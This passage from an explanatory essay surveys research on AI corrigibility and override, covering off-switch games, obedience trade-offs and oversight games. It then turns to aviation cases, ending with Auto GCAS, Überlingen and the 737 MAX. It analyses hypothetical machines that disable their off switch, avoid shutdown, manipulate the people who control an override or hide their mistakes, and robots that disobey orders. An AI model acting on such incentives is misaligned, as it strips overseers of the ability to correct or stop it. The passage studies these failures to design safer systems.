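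A machine can also be too uncertain about what a person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a machine that sees a noisy signal of the person's preferences. The machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many possible actions.

### Carey's objection

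Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that an off switch is most useful when something in the machine is wrong, and that this is exactly when the theorem may not apply. He describes a machine that must choose between two routes. The safe route is worth 1 to the person, and the risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. She knows which value the risky route has and advises the machine, but the machine makes the choice.

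The machine has a 90% chance of calculating these values correctly. In the other 10% of cases a programmer has put a plus sign where there should be a minus, so the machine values the risky route at 2 or 54. Nothing in its model allows for such an error. It takes the risky route whatever she advises, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. She therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases. A machine without the error would bring her 1.5 on average by following her advice, so the most she can expect overall is

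0.9 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

An off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it. Being off is worth 0, which is also less than 2 or 54. The machine's model allows for occasional mistakes by the person, so it can dismiss her order to switch off as a mistake.

Carey then considers a machine with a hard-coded switch that shuts it down on command, whatever it calculates. The person can order every machine to take the safe route and shut down any that sets off on the risky one. This policy is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If having no machine is worth 0, the machine gives a net benefit only with the switch. To give one without it, the sign error would have to affect fewer than about 6% of machines. With the switch, the person never does worse than 0, however common the error is. As with the simple fallback controller, the guarantee depends on one small part that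 engineers can check separately.

The off-switch theorem remains valid, but its conclusion about benefit requires the machine's probabilities to be correct, and the faulty machine's are not. More observation won't correct them, because the correct formula isn't among the possibilities the machine considers.

A hard-coded switch has a weakness of its own. If the switch works only in certain situations, a faulty machine may take a route that avoids them. Carey considers two ways to prevent this:

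- *A large reward for shutting down* removes the reason to avoid the switch, but machines without the error then shut down too, so the person gains nothing.
- *Compensation equal to whatever the machine expected to gain by continuing* should make it indifferent to being off. In Carey's simple version, however, a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make the machine avoid it.

He also examines a safeguard in which the machine follows orders for a trial period and acts on its own judgment only if its model has predicted those orders well. The safeguard fails if the machine can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, because it correctly predicts that the person will choose "the action", passes the trial, and then keeps carrying out the bad version.

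Carey wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify. Even if much of the machine's other software is wrong, the machine should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game, so he objects to relying on uncertainty alone rather than to the framework.

### Replies to Carey

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already warned that an overconfident machine would be hard to correct, and had left the problem of model errors for future work. In a comment on the essay he wrote with Freedman, Gleave writes that, as far as he knows, Hadfield-Menell's group never claimed to have solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. He adds that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. A hard-coded switch can also be implemented wrongly, but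 a small module is much easier to check than everything a machine assumes about human preferences. Carey chose the 10% error rate and the loss of 50 for illustration, so his example proves that the guarantee can fail but doesn't show that it often would.

Gleave also doubts that people want strict obedience. He would rather have an assistant that asks only when it is uncertain than one that asks before every minor action, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated. But he accepts that Carey's problem returns once a machine has learned all it can. If it is wrongly convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream, it may treat her request for chocolate as a bias against admitting that she has plain tastes. He concludes that designers need some of both approaches, and that no good theory yet combines them.

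A machine that only watches a person may never become that certain about what the person wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves this for cases where the best actions for one goal are also among the best for another.

Suppose taking down a mug is the only good first step for making coffee, but one of two equally good first steps for making tea. If both drinks were equally likely at first, seeing even a perfectly rational person take a mug raises the probability of coffee only to two-thirds, so the machine still has a reason to ask. But the machine is uncertain only among the goals its designers included, and the faulty machine in Carey's example does not allow for its own sign error.

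## How accepting override and benefiting people are related

A robot that obeyed every order as automatically as Carey's machine obeys its hard-coded switch would give people full control, but it would also carry out their mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this trade-off. In its model, a person orders an action in each round, and the robot either does it or does something else. The person knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order, and the robot has to learn what she wants from her orders.

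### What perfect obedience costs

Obedience is the probability that the robot does what the person orders. The autonomy advantage is the expected extra value from the robot's own choice compared with following the order. When the robot obeys, its choice and the order are the same action, so the extra value is zero. Any advantage has to come from the rounds in which it disobeys:

autonomy advantage = (1 − obedience) × (average gain when the robot disobeys)

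A robot that always obeys has an obedience of 1, so its autonomy advantage is 0. It may still save the person work and leave her better off than she would be without a robot, but it can't improve on her decisions.

Suppose a robot does a woman's online shopping. She always prefers the same kind of delivery, either cheap or fast, but orders the wrong one a fifth of the time. The robot initially considers both preferences equally likely. If she orders cheap delivery three times and then fast, the odds that she prefers cheap delivery are 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 16 to 1, because each order is four times as likely to be right as wrong. The robot should therefore disobey the fourth order. In the long run it will obey four orders in five, and she will get the delivery she prefers every time instead of four times in five. If the right delivery is worth 1 more than the wrong one, the autonomy advantage is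 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 per order.

Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot always obeys a person if and only if she is rational, meaning she always orders what is best for her. If she never errs, the robot considers only preferences under which all her orders, including the latest, were the best choice, so it has no reason to disobey. If she does err, a robot that keeps learning will eventually recognize some of her errors and do better by disobeying. The proof assumes that one round doesn't affect the next and that the robot's initial beliefs allow for her true preferences.

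In the simulations, the robot chose in each round among ten actions, each described by ten randomly drawn features. It had to learn how much the person cared about each feature, and it used the maximum likelihood estimate, the one that made her past orders most probable. As it learned, it did better than an obedient robot would have, and its advantage rose towards the maximum possible. Its obedience fell until it followed only orders that were the best choice. People who made more mistakes gained more in the end, but the robot took longer to learn what they wanted.

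### When the robot's model of the person is wrong

Those results depend on the robot having the right list of features. When Milli and colleagues removed features the person cared about, the robot disobeyed more often than it should have. Its autonomy advantage could become negative, which means the person would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. Extra features made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than one that always obeyed and eventually reached the maximum advantage.

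For example, suppose the shopping robot considers price and delivery time but not allergies, and the person orders a cereal that costs more and arrives later because it contains no nuts. If the robot assumes that she dislikes paying more and waiting longer, no weighting of the two makes this the best choice, so it will always treat the order as a mistake. A robot that also tracked the color of the box might attribute the order to her taste in colors and obey it. After enough orders, it would learn that she doesn't care about color.

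Milli and colleagues tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys the first ten orders while it checks its own model. For each order, it works out whether it would have obeyed if it had seen no others. A robot that uses maximum likelihood will follow almost any first order that some set of preferences could justify, so if it would have rejected several of the ten, its list of features is probably incomplete and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the safeguard when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

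The robot that is best in theory was more sensitive to errors in its model of the person than the approximate, maximum likelihood robot. The best robot weighs the person's orders against its initial beliefs, so it needs to know how prone she is to error. The maximum likelihood robot chooses the same actions even if it misjudges how prone she is to error, as long as her mistakes follow the assumed pattern.

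Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should eventually aim for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but should err towards obedience for now, because any model of human preferences will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. Even a small chance of error can justify this. With a complete model, the shopping robot gains 0.2 per order by sometimes disobeying instead of always obeying. If disobeying would lose an average of 5 per order when the model is missing a feature such as an allergy, the robot should always obey once the chance of a missing feature exceeds 0.2 ÷ 5.2, or about 4%.

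### When deference is enough for net benefit

An obedient machine can still leave people worse off than having no machine, if they use it badly. Carey and Tom Everitt looked for conditions that rule this out in their 2023 paper *Human Control*, and called the combination "shutdown instructability". Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates it for a machine that proposes an action and a person who either approves it or orders a shutdown:

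- *Obedience.* If the person orders a shutdown, the machine always shuts down. This is narrower than obedience in Milli and colleagues' sense, because it covers only one kind of order.
- *Vigilance.* The person orders a shutdown whenever the action has a lower expected value than shutting down, given what she has seen and what the machine has told her.
- *Caution.* Shutting down immediately has an expected value of at least 0.

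Obedience, vigilance and caution together guarantee that the expected result is at least 0. Suppose the machine always waits for the human's decision. If she orders a shutdown, obedience ensures that she gets the value of shutting down. If she approves the action, vigilance ensures that its expected value is at least as high. So whatever she has seen and heard, she can expect at least the value of shutting down. Averaged over everything she might see and hear, the expected result is therefore at least that of an immediate shutdown, which caution ensures is at least 0. This is a net benefit if 0 represents how well off she would be without the machine.

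A vigilant human may approve an action that turns out badly, as long as approving it was the better choice given what she knew. But she can't be vigilant if the machine hides its mistakes from her. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) therefore describes this condition as keeping a person informed enough to request a shutdown when one would help.

Whether switching a system off is cautious depends on what switching off does. A drone that cuts its motors in midair when someone presses the off switch doesn't meet the provable-benefit condition, while one that lands safely might.

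### Each property without the other

Shutdown instructability includes a condition on the person and another on the situation, whereas corrigibility concerns only the machine. A machine is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people who order it. Nayebi takes his criteria for corrigibility from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. A corrigible machine shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent people from asking, doesn't try to bring about its own shutdown, creates only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursues its task.

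Nayebi proves that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent by giving an example of each without the other. In one, a corrigible machine proposes an action worth −2 and waits honestly for a decision. Shutting down is worth −1, but the person approves everything, so the result is −2. This breaks both vigilance and caution. The table also shows what happens when only one of the two fails:

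| Value of the action | Value of shutting down | Person | Result | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | approves everything | −2 | vigilance and caution |
| −2 | 0 | approves everything | −2 | vigilance |
| −2 | −1 | vigilant | −1 | caution |
| −2 | 0 | vigilant | 0 | neither |

The machine behaves the same way in every row. Whether people avoid a loss depends on how they use the switch and what happens when they use it.

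In the opposite example, a machine disables its switch and carries out an action that is always worth slightly more than 0, while shutting down is worth exactly 0. People benefit even though the machine isn't corrigible, so benefit doesn't imply corrigibility. However, the example stipulates that the action is always good, so nobody would ever need the switch. In a real deployment, someone would have to know that the action is always good before giving up the switch.

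Nayebi's independence result doesn't conflict with Carey and Everitt's guarantee. Accepting shutdown ensures net benefit only when combined with vigilance and caution, and both of his examples are compatible with that.

### Ranking obedience above usefulness

To make a machine corrigible, Nayebi gives it five objectives and adds up its scores on them, with weights that reflect their priority. The weights must be far enough apart that no gain on the less important objectives can make up for acting without permission, lying or causing side effects. The following weights, chosen for illustration, meet his conditions if the smallest possible side-effect penalty, other than zero, is 0.5:

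| Objective | Range of scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the person's decision | −1 to 1 | 10 |
| Preserve access to the off switch | −1 to 0 | 7 |
| Tell the truth | −1 to 1 | 6 |
| Avoid side effects | −1 to 0 | 5 |
| Do the task well | −1 to 1 | 1 |

A machine that acts without permission loses 20 points, because its score for waiting falls from 1 to −1. It could gain at most 19 in return (12 for truthfulness, 5 for avoiding side effects and 2 for the task), so it always waits for permission. Lying loses it 12 points and can gain it at most 7. Even the smallest side effect loses it 2.5 points, while the task can gain it at most 2. The proof assumes that the machine can always find a truthful message that reduces the side-effect penalty to zero.

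In the off-switch game, a machine has less reason to wait for a person who makes more mistakes. Nayebi's machine waits however often she errs, so the benefit depends on her vigilance. It also needs her approval for every action, so it isn't an autonomous system in the sense used here. Because the machine gives up the autonomy advantage, its guarantee avoids the trade-off that Milli and colleagues found.

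A real machine would have to learn these objectives from data, and it would make errors. Nayebi proves that the probability of a violation, meaning that the machine acts without permission, lies or causes side effects, is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × model error)

where C depends on the margins between gains and losses. With the example weights, the margins are 20 − 19 = 1, 12 − 7 = 5 and 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so C is 1/1 + 1/5 + 1/0.5 = 3.2. To guarantee a violation rate below 1%, even a perfect planner would have to estimate its total score to within about 0.0008 points, on a scale that spans 46. It would have to be this accurate in every possible situation. The paper's abstract refers to mean squared error, but a machine can have a small average error and still be badly wrong in rare cases. Increasing the weights would widen the margins, but it would also magnify any errors in the objectives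 they apply to.

A test of net benefit allows far more violations, in which the machine acts without permission. If the machine's expected task value is 0.5 when it commits no violation and at least −1 when it does, the overall expected value stays at or above 0 as long as violations occur in no more than 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one-third, of cases.

Nayebi extends his results to several rounds and to copies that the machine makes of itself, which inherit its objectives. With weights alone, the proof works only if the machine values each round at less than a third of the one before. Otherwise it relies on capping rewards. The bound on violations also soon becomes too loose to be useful. If each round counts for 0.3 of the previous one, the bound over ten rounds is about 73,000 times the error term it starts from. The multi-round guarantee of net benefit is weaker still. It requires the machine's worst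 result without a violation to be at least as good as the best possible result in any round. Only a machine that always achieves the maximum could meet this condition, and even then the formula allows no error.

This problem arises because the proof allows the baseline, shutting down, to be worth as much as the best possible result. If shutting down is worth exactly 0 in every round, similar reasoning gives a usable condition like the one for a single round.

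### What no general test can decide

An attacker might replace the machine's objectives, and Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every altered machine and environment, whether the machine would ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, someone could build a machine that runs it and violates corrigibility if and only if the program finishes. A test that always predicted violations could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for all programs.

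The proof concerns a single test for all machines over unlimited time. Engineers can still prove that one particular machine, built to be easy to check, will always stop on command. Nayebi thinks developers are unlikely to limit themselves to such machines, so he proposes limiting the number of steps instead. A tester can then run the machine many times in a simulation and count the violations.

He claims this can establish whether the chance of a violation within those steps is zero. But the test he describes reports "safe" whenever its estimate is below one-quarter, so a machine that misbehaves in one run out of a hundred would usually pass. A larger sample and a stricter threshold could show that violations are rare in the simulation, but not that they are impossible.

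### When a machine may act without asking

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) looks for conditions under which a machine can safely ask less often. In each round, the machine chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the person chooses whether to trust or oversee it. She can replace or stop the action only if the machine asks and she oversees. Overman and Bayati deliberately gave her no override when the machine acts, to represent situations where forcing an intervention would be too costly or impossible.

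In their main version, the person and the machine receive the same payoff. It includes a large penalty for an unsafe action, and small ones for asking and overseeing. One experiment set these at 50, 0.1 and 0.1. Suppose a proposed action has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and that asking and overseeing together always prevent the harm. The payoffs for one round, ignoring any other penalties, are:

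| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Machine acts | −5.0 | −5.1 |
| Machine asks | −5.1 | −0.2 |

Asking and overseeing are worthwhile if the chance of harm is greater than 0.2 ÷ 50, or 0.4%.

Overman and Bayati prove that if the machine gains by acting instead of asking, the person doesn't lose. The theorem has two conditions:

- *A shared score.* Whenever one player alone changes strategy, that player's payoff and the shared score change by the same amount. Game theorists call this a potential game.
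- *No hidden value in being asked.* Apart from any change in the shared score, the person loses nothing when the machine stops asking.

If the machine gains by acting without asking, the shared score rises by the same amount. The person's payoff changes by that amount plus any separate effect of no longer being asked. The theorem's second condition requires that this separate effect is never negative, so the person can't lose. That condition would fail for a nurse who keeps her skills sharp by answering the machine's questions, because she would lose that practice.

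Identical payoffs satisfy both conditions, but then the theorem is true by definition, because anything that benefits the machine benefits the person equally. The difficulty is giving the machine the right payoff, which includes a list of unsafe actions. Small differences between payoffs can matter a lot. If each player's payoff differs from a common one by up to 0.1 per round, and each round counts for 0.99 of the one before, the person could lose up to 40, which is close to the penalty for an unsafe action.

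The theorem also assumes that the person's behavior stays fixed. In the table, if she always trusts the machine, both gain 0.1 when it acts instead of asking, but they are still 4.8 worse off than if it asked and she oversaw. Neither can fix this alone, because the payoff falls to −5.1 if only one changes. They could therefore settle into a routine in which the machine never asks and the person never checks. Overman and Bayati prove that if a safe arrangement exists, there is one that uses the least possible oversight and that neither player can improve on alone without making it unsafe. But their guarantee that learning will settle on a stable arrangement doesn't rule out the unsafe one.

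In the researchers' experiments, learning did lead to safe arrangements. In one, a machine had learned a route across a grid before they put lava in three places along it. The simulated overseer could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28%.

Another experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant operates tools such as email or a smart lock. Separately trained versions of one language model played the machine and the person. After training, the machine asked the person in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated person checked in 99.8% of risky situations and 2.7% of safe ones. The researchers had labeled the situations as risky or safe in advance, and they designed the experiment so that no violation could occur when the machine asked and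 the person checked. The results therefore show that the two models learned to coordinate, but not that a real person would notice the danger or correct it.

### When a machine counts an override as a loss

A machine whose payoff isn't tied to the person's may have a reason to avoid override. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) analyzes a machine with a "settled" goal, meaning that it expects no benefit from having its goal, or its mistakes in pursuing that goal, corrected. Suppose the machine expects a result worth 100 without interference and sees a 10% chance of an override that would reduce that value by 60. Its expected result is then worth 94. Halving the chance of an override would raise this to 97, so the machine has an incentive to do so if the attempt itself reduces the value by less than 3 and changes nothing else.

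This applies to almost any goal that takes time to achieve, and Clark admits that it follows almost directly from the definitions. The incentive reverses if the machine expects overrides to correct its errors, because it then has a reason to keep the switch working, as in the off-switch game. If half of the overrides would lower its result by 60 and the other half would raise it by 100, an override adds 20 on average, and a 10% chance of one adds 2 to the expected result.

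Clark also argues that a machine that aims at human welfare could keep people from ever using the override. It can't achieve its goal by getting rid of humanity, but it could make itself indispensable to the people who control the override, or it could influence what they know.

Suppose the machine adds up the welfare of a million people, each with a maximum of 1, and 100 of them control the override. Even if manipulating those 100 people reduced their welfare to zero, the total would fall by at most 100. If fewer overrides then raised everyone else's welfare by an average of 0.0002, that would add about 200. The manipulation would therefore increase the machine's total, unless its other drawbacks or risks outweighed the gain.

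This reasoning fails if the machine treats the overseers' independence as a strict limit instead of one more quantity in a sum. It also fails if living under accountable control is part of everyone's welfare, because manipulating the overseers then harms everyone. And if the overseers would rarely intervene, the machine has little to gain by influencing them.

A low override rate is therefore ambiguous. People may intervene less because they have accurate information and have learned that the machine works well, or because the machine has shaped what they see. Clark notes that the two cases can look the same to the overseers.

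Clark's argument shows the direction of the incentive, but not its strength or whether any machine will act on it. There is disagreement about how many real systems have settled goals. The argument also applies only to machines that rank all outcomes on a single scale, and some researchers have proposed building machines that don't, so that they will accept shutdown.

### Requiring both

If developers could make a machine with almost any goal accept override, its acceptance would not be evidence that the goal was good. Hudson claims to have a way to do this. The machine can refuse updates to its goal, including shutdown, without penalty. Its reward for each action is the value it predicts under its original goal if it refuses updates, plus a small bonus if it actually accepts them. It receives this reward when it chooses the action and gives no weight to later rewards.

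In Hudson's example, a machine can walk directly to a target or make a detour to disable a shutdown signal. Suppose that, if it refuses updates, the direct route is worth 10 and the detour 9. With a bonus of 0.1 for accepting updates, the direct route is worth 10.1 and the detour 9.1, so the machine takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. Hudson proves that, until someone sends an update, the bonus doesn't reduce performance on the original goal. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't include preserving that goal, and that blocking updates by any means other than refusing them lowers the machine's performance at least slightly.

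The same construction would work if the target were something harmful. Hudson accordingly leaves the conditions of vigilance and caution to the original goal.

A deployment criterion should therefore require benefit and acceptance of override separately. In terms of the conditions above, someone has to show that:

- people do at least as well with the machine as under the chosen baseline;
- the machine shuts down when ordered to, and doesn't interfere with the order or with the information behind it;
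- the people in charge notice when they should stop it;
- stopping it is safe.

If the last three conditions hold exactly and the right baseline is having no machine, Carey and Everitt's result implies net benefit. But overseers miss things, and the baseline is often an existing tool, so net benefit usually needs separate evidence.

The two requirements can conflict, because a perfectly obedient system loses the autonomy advantage. The conflict is smaller if strict obedience applies only to orders to stop. The shopping robot could question an order to buy something but always obey an order not to. When stopping is safe, obeying a mistaken order to stop loses only the value of the action, while ignoring a correct one can allow all the damage that stopping would have prevented.

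Suppose four in five stop orders are mistakes that each lose 1 unit of benefit when obeyed, and the fifth prevents a loss of 10. Obeying every order gives an average net benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 per order. A machine that could identify and ignore the mistaken orders would gain another 0.8 per order, but someone would have to show that it could identify them reliably before allowing it to ignore any.

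## Designing the override: who may use it, when, and how control changes hands

The argument that an autonomous system should always obey an order to stop holds only if stopping is safe. An aircraft in flight can't simply stop, and a pilot who takes over from its software may have only seconds to find out what is wrong. Whether an override helps her depends on how engineers designed it and what she knows at that moment.

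### What the designer has to settle

The designer first decides who may override the machine. Murphy and Woods's alternative second law is that a robot "must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles", so it need not obey everyone. It might ignore a hacker, and ask a user who exceeds her authority to have a superior confirm the order. A hospital delivery robot could stop for anyone, but take a new destination only from staff and a new speed limit only from an engineer. Letting more people stop the robot than redirect it makes sense if a mistaken stop does little harm.

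Designers also have to decide which functions people may override. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements for human-robot teams from standards, regulations and research. One calls for an operator to be able to take "partial or full manual control". Another lets the operator change the system's settings, but only within its limits for safety and performance. Murphy and Woods think that, where conditions demand very short reaction times, designers may prevent a pilot from overriding commands that keep the aircraft within its safe range of speeds and angles.

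The designer must also decide how late control can change hands. A design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Mavridou and colleagues include, recommends basing early warnings of a failure on how long the user needs to adjust. Suppose an automated car traveling at 30 meters per second detects a blocked lane 300 meters ahead, and can brake comfortably at 3 meters per second squared. It needs 30² ÷ (2 × 3) = 150 meters to stop. That leaves the driver 150 meters, or 5 seconds, to take over before the car must start braking. If she needs 7 seconds to look up and understand the traffic, asking her to take over will not protect her. Slowing down in advance can help a handover more than a louder alarm, because at 20 meters per second the car needs only 67 meters to stop and she has almost 12 seconds to take over.

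If nobody responds, the machine needs a fallback. Murphy and Woods's alternative third law gives a robot enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as protecting itself allows a smooth transfer of control to others. They compare a robot that depends entirely on a remote operator to an astronaut who must ask mission control for permission to duck. The requirements that Mavridou and colleagues collected include stopping or steering away when a safety threshold is exceeded, and staying in a safe state when a transfer of control fails. One industrial standard allows a robot to resume work after a failure only when someone deliberately restarts it from outside the shared workspace.

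The hardest decision is whether the machine may ever overrule the person. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the system's performance. A machine that can overrule the operator reduces direct control, so it needs stronger evidence of good performance. But operators who have the power to intervene may still not use their judgment. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator who reflexively approves every recommended strike exercises little judgment, if any.

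Experts whom Mavridou and colleagues interviewed also questioned the assumption that control should pass only from the person to the robot. They described situations, especially errors and emergencies, in which a robot might have to guide someone or temporarily take over. Fighter pilots have flown with a system that can temporarily take control since 2014.

### A system that waits until the last moment

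In a tight turn, the forces on a fighter pilot can drain blood from the brain until the pilot loses consciousness. A conscious pilot can also lose track of which way is up and fly a working aircraft into the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, ground collisions account for about half of all F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. An unconscious pilot can't respond to an alarm, and a disoriented pilot may respond by steering the wrong way.

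The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb at about five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* gives its three requirements in order of priority:

1. *Do no harm.* The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
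2. *Do not impede.* It must let the pilot fly low, use weapons, maneuver in combat and fly in close formation, and act only when this is necessary to prevent a ground collision.
3. *Avoid collisions.* It must maneuver automatically to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

Preventing crashes, the purpose of the system, comes last in its priorities. An earlier recovery would leave a wider margin above the ground, but it would also interrupt pilots who were deliberately flying low. Pilots can turn the system off, and they then lose its protection. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) cites a pilot who thought a single mistake by the system would probably lead other pilots to turn it off.

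To find out how late the system should act, engineers asked pilots to fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their limit of comfort. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that the pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. From these flights, the engineers estimated the point after which pilots would no longer find an automatic recovery a nuisance. The "nuisance budget" is the time between that point and the last moment at which the aircraft can still clear the ground. Earlier designs had used height above the ground, which is a poor guide because a steep dive leaves much less time than level flight at the same height.

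Waiting also gives the system better evidence about the pilot. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 pilots are unconscious in 100,000 dives. If the system acts when 1% of alert pilots have yet to pull up, it interrupts about 1,000 of them to save 10 unconscious ones. If it waits until only one alert pilot in 100,000 has yet to pull up, it interrupts about one. By then, a pilot's failure to pull up is strong evidence that he needs help, so the system is very unlikely to be acting against his wishes.

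The pilot's override turned out to be dangerous. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an account of flight tests by a US and Swedish team in 1998, reports that pilots insisted on final authority, so the team at first let them override the recovery at any time. The tests then showed that moving the stick even slightly in the wrong direction for 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. In one demonstration the aircraft was diving at 55 degrees and 530 knots, fast enough to lose about 220 feet in that time.

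In the 1998 prototype, the team responded by locking the pilot out of roll and yaw (turning the nose left or right) during a recovery. He could still pull the nose up harder, and he could switch off the recovery with a paddle at the base of the stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. This design distinguishes a deliberate order from a startled or confused movement. Combining a partial lockout with an override may also explain why accounts of the operational system seem to disagree. Space Daily's *NASA-Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot In Fourth Confirmed Rescue* describes a system that locks the pilot's controls, while Defence Blog describes one with a pilot override.

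An alert pilot also got a warning in time to act on it. About five seconds before a recovery, two arrowheads appeared on the transparent display in front of him and moved towards each other. When they met, a voice called "Fly-up!" and the system took over. When the aircraft was climbing clear of the terrain, the voice announced "You got it!", so he knew he was in control again. Lyons and colleagues found that the arrowheads helped test pilots trust the system, but warned that pilots might also use the arrowheads to fly closer to the ground.

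By the end of testing in 2010, the system had carried out 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Airman Magazine. The magazine also reports that a student lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His instructor repeatedly radioed him to recover, and the system pulled his aircraft out of its dive when he had less than four seconds to live.

Hobbs and Li count 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved since the fleet began using the system in 2014. The Air Force had expected it to save 10 lives and 14 or more aircraft over the fleet's remaining service life. These figures count rescues, so they don't show whether pilots took more risks because they relied on the system. But an unconscious pilot seconds from the ground would almost certainly have died without it, which makes the benefit unusually clear. The system has been on the F-35 since 2019, and Aviation Week's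 *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will install it on two more types of aircraft.

An unrestricted right of override lowered the joint result in the tests. A narrower right does not harm an unconscious pilot, and it lets an alert pilot stop a recovery he can see is wrong, for example because of a mistake in the terrain map. The option to switch the system off may also have saved lives indirectly, if pilots would otherwise have refused to fly with it.

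### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, near the town of Überlingen. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. When two of these systems detect a likely collision, they coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The pilots have to carry out the instructions themselves.

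Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in their 2004 report:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
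| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent by radio |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 34,900 feet |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

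The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds to choose between the two instructions, and their information was poor. The controller told them the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left. He was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled a visual warning that would have alerted him to the conflict earlier. He didn't know what TCAS had advised, and he missed the Boeing crew's report that they were descending.

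Either source of instructions would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. TCAS would have sent them in opposite directions. The controller wanted the Tupolev to descend while the Boeing stayed level at 36,000 feet, which would have taken the Tupolev about 1,100 feet below it. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, and as with the wheelchair and the pillar, two safe instructions became dangerous when combined.

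The Tupolev crew's freedom to reject the machine's advice made the joint result worse that night. But the BFU looked beyond pilot error and found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Tupolev's operating manual gave great weight to air traffic control. There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided after one crew followed a controller against TCAS. About 100 people were injured in the violent maneuver that avoided the crash.

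In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, clarified that pilots must follow an instruction to climb or descend from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), even if a controller orders something else, and must never maneuver in the opposite direction. Once the controller knows about the instruction, he must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. The rule gives TCAS priority over the controller for less than a minute, in the one situation where it has fresher information about the two aircraft's heights and can coordinate their maneuvers directly.

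Pilots may depart from a TCAS instruction if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall or of the ground ahead take precedence over it. The crew can therefore still overrule the machine, but for reasons they can see from the cockpit and that TCAS doesn't take into account. The priority given to TCAS also depends on the quality of its advice, which engineers have to verify separately. A later version is better at detecting when one crew isn't following its instructions, so it can reverse its advice to the other crew.

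### The switches on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal tail when a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The original MCAS used only one such sensor at a time. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the aircraft was flying normally.

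On paper, the pilots had several ways to resist:

| Pilot's action | Effect | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Pull back on the control column | Raises the nose | Didn't stop MCAS, although pulling back had interrupted automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s |
| Press the electric trim switches | Stops MCAS and moves the tail back | MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switches |
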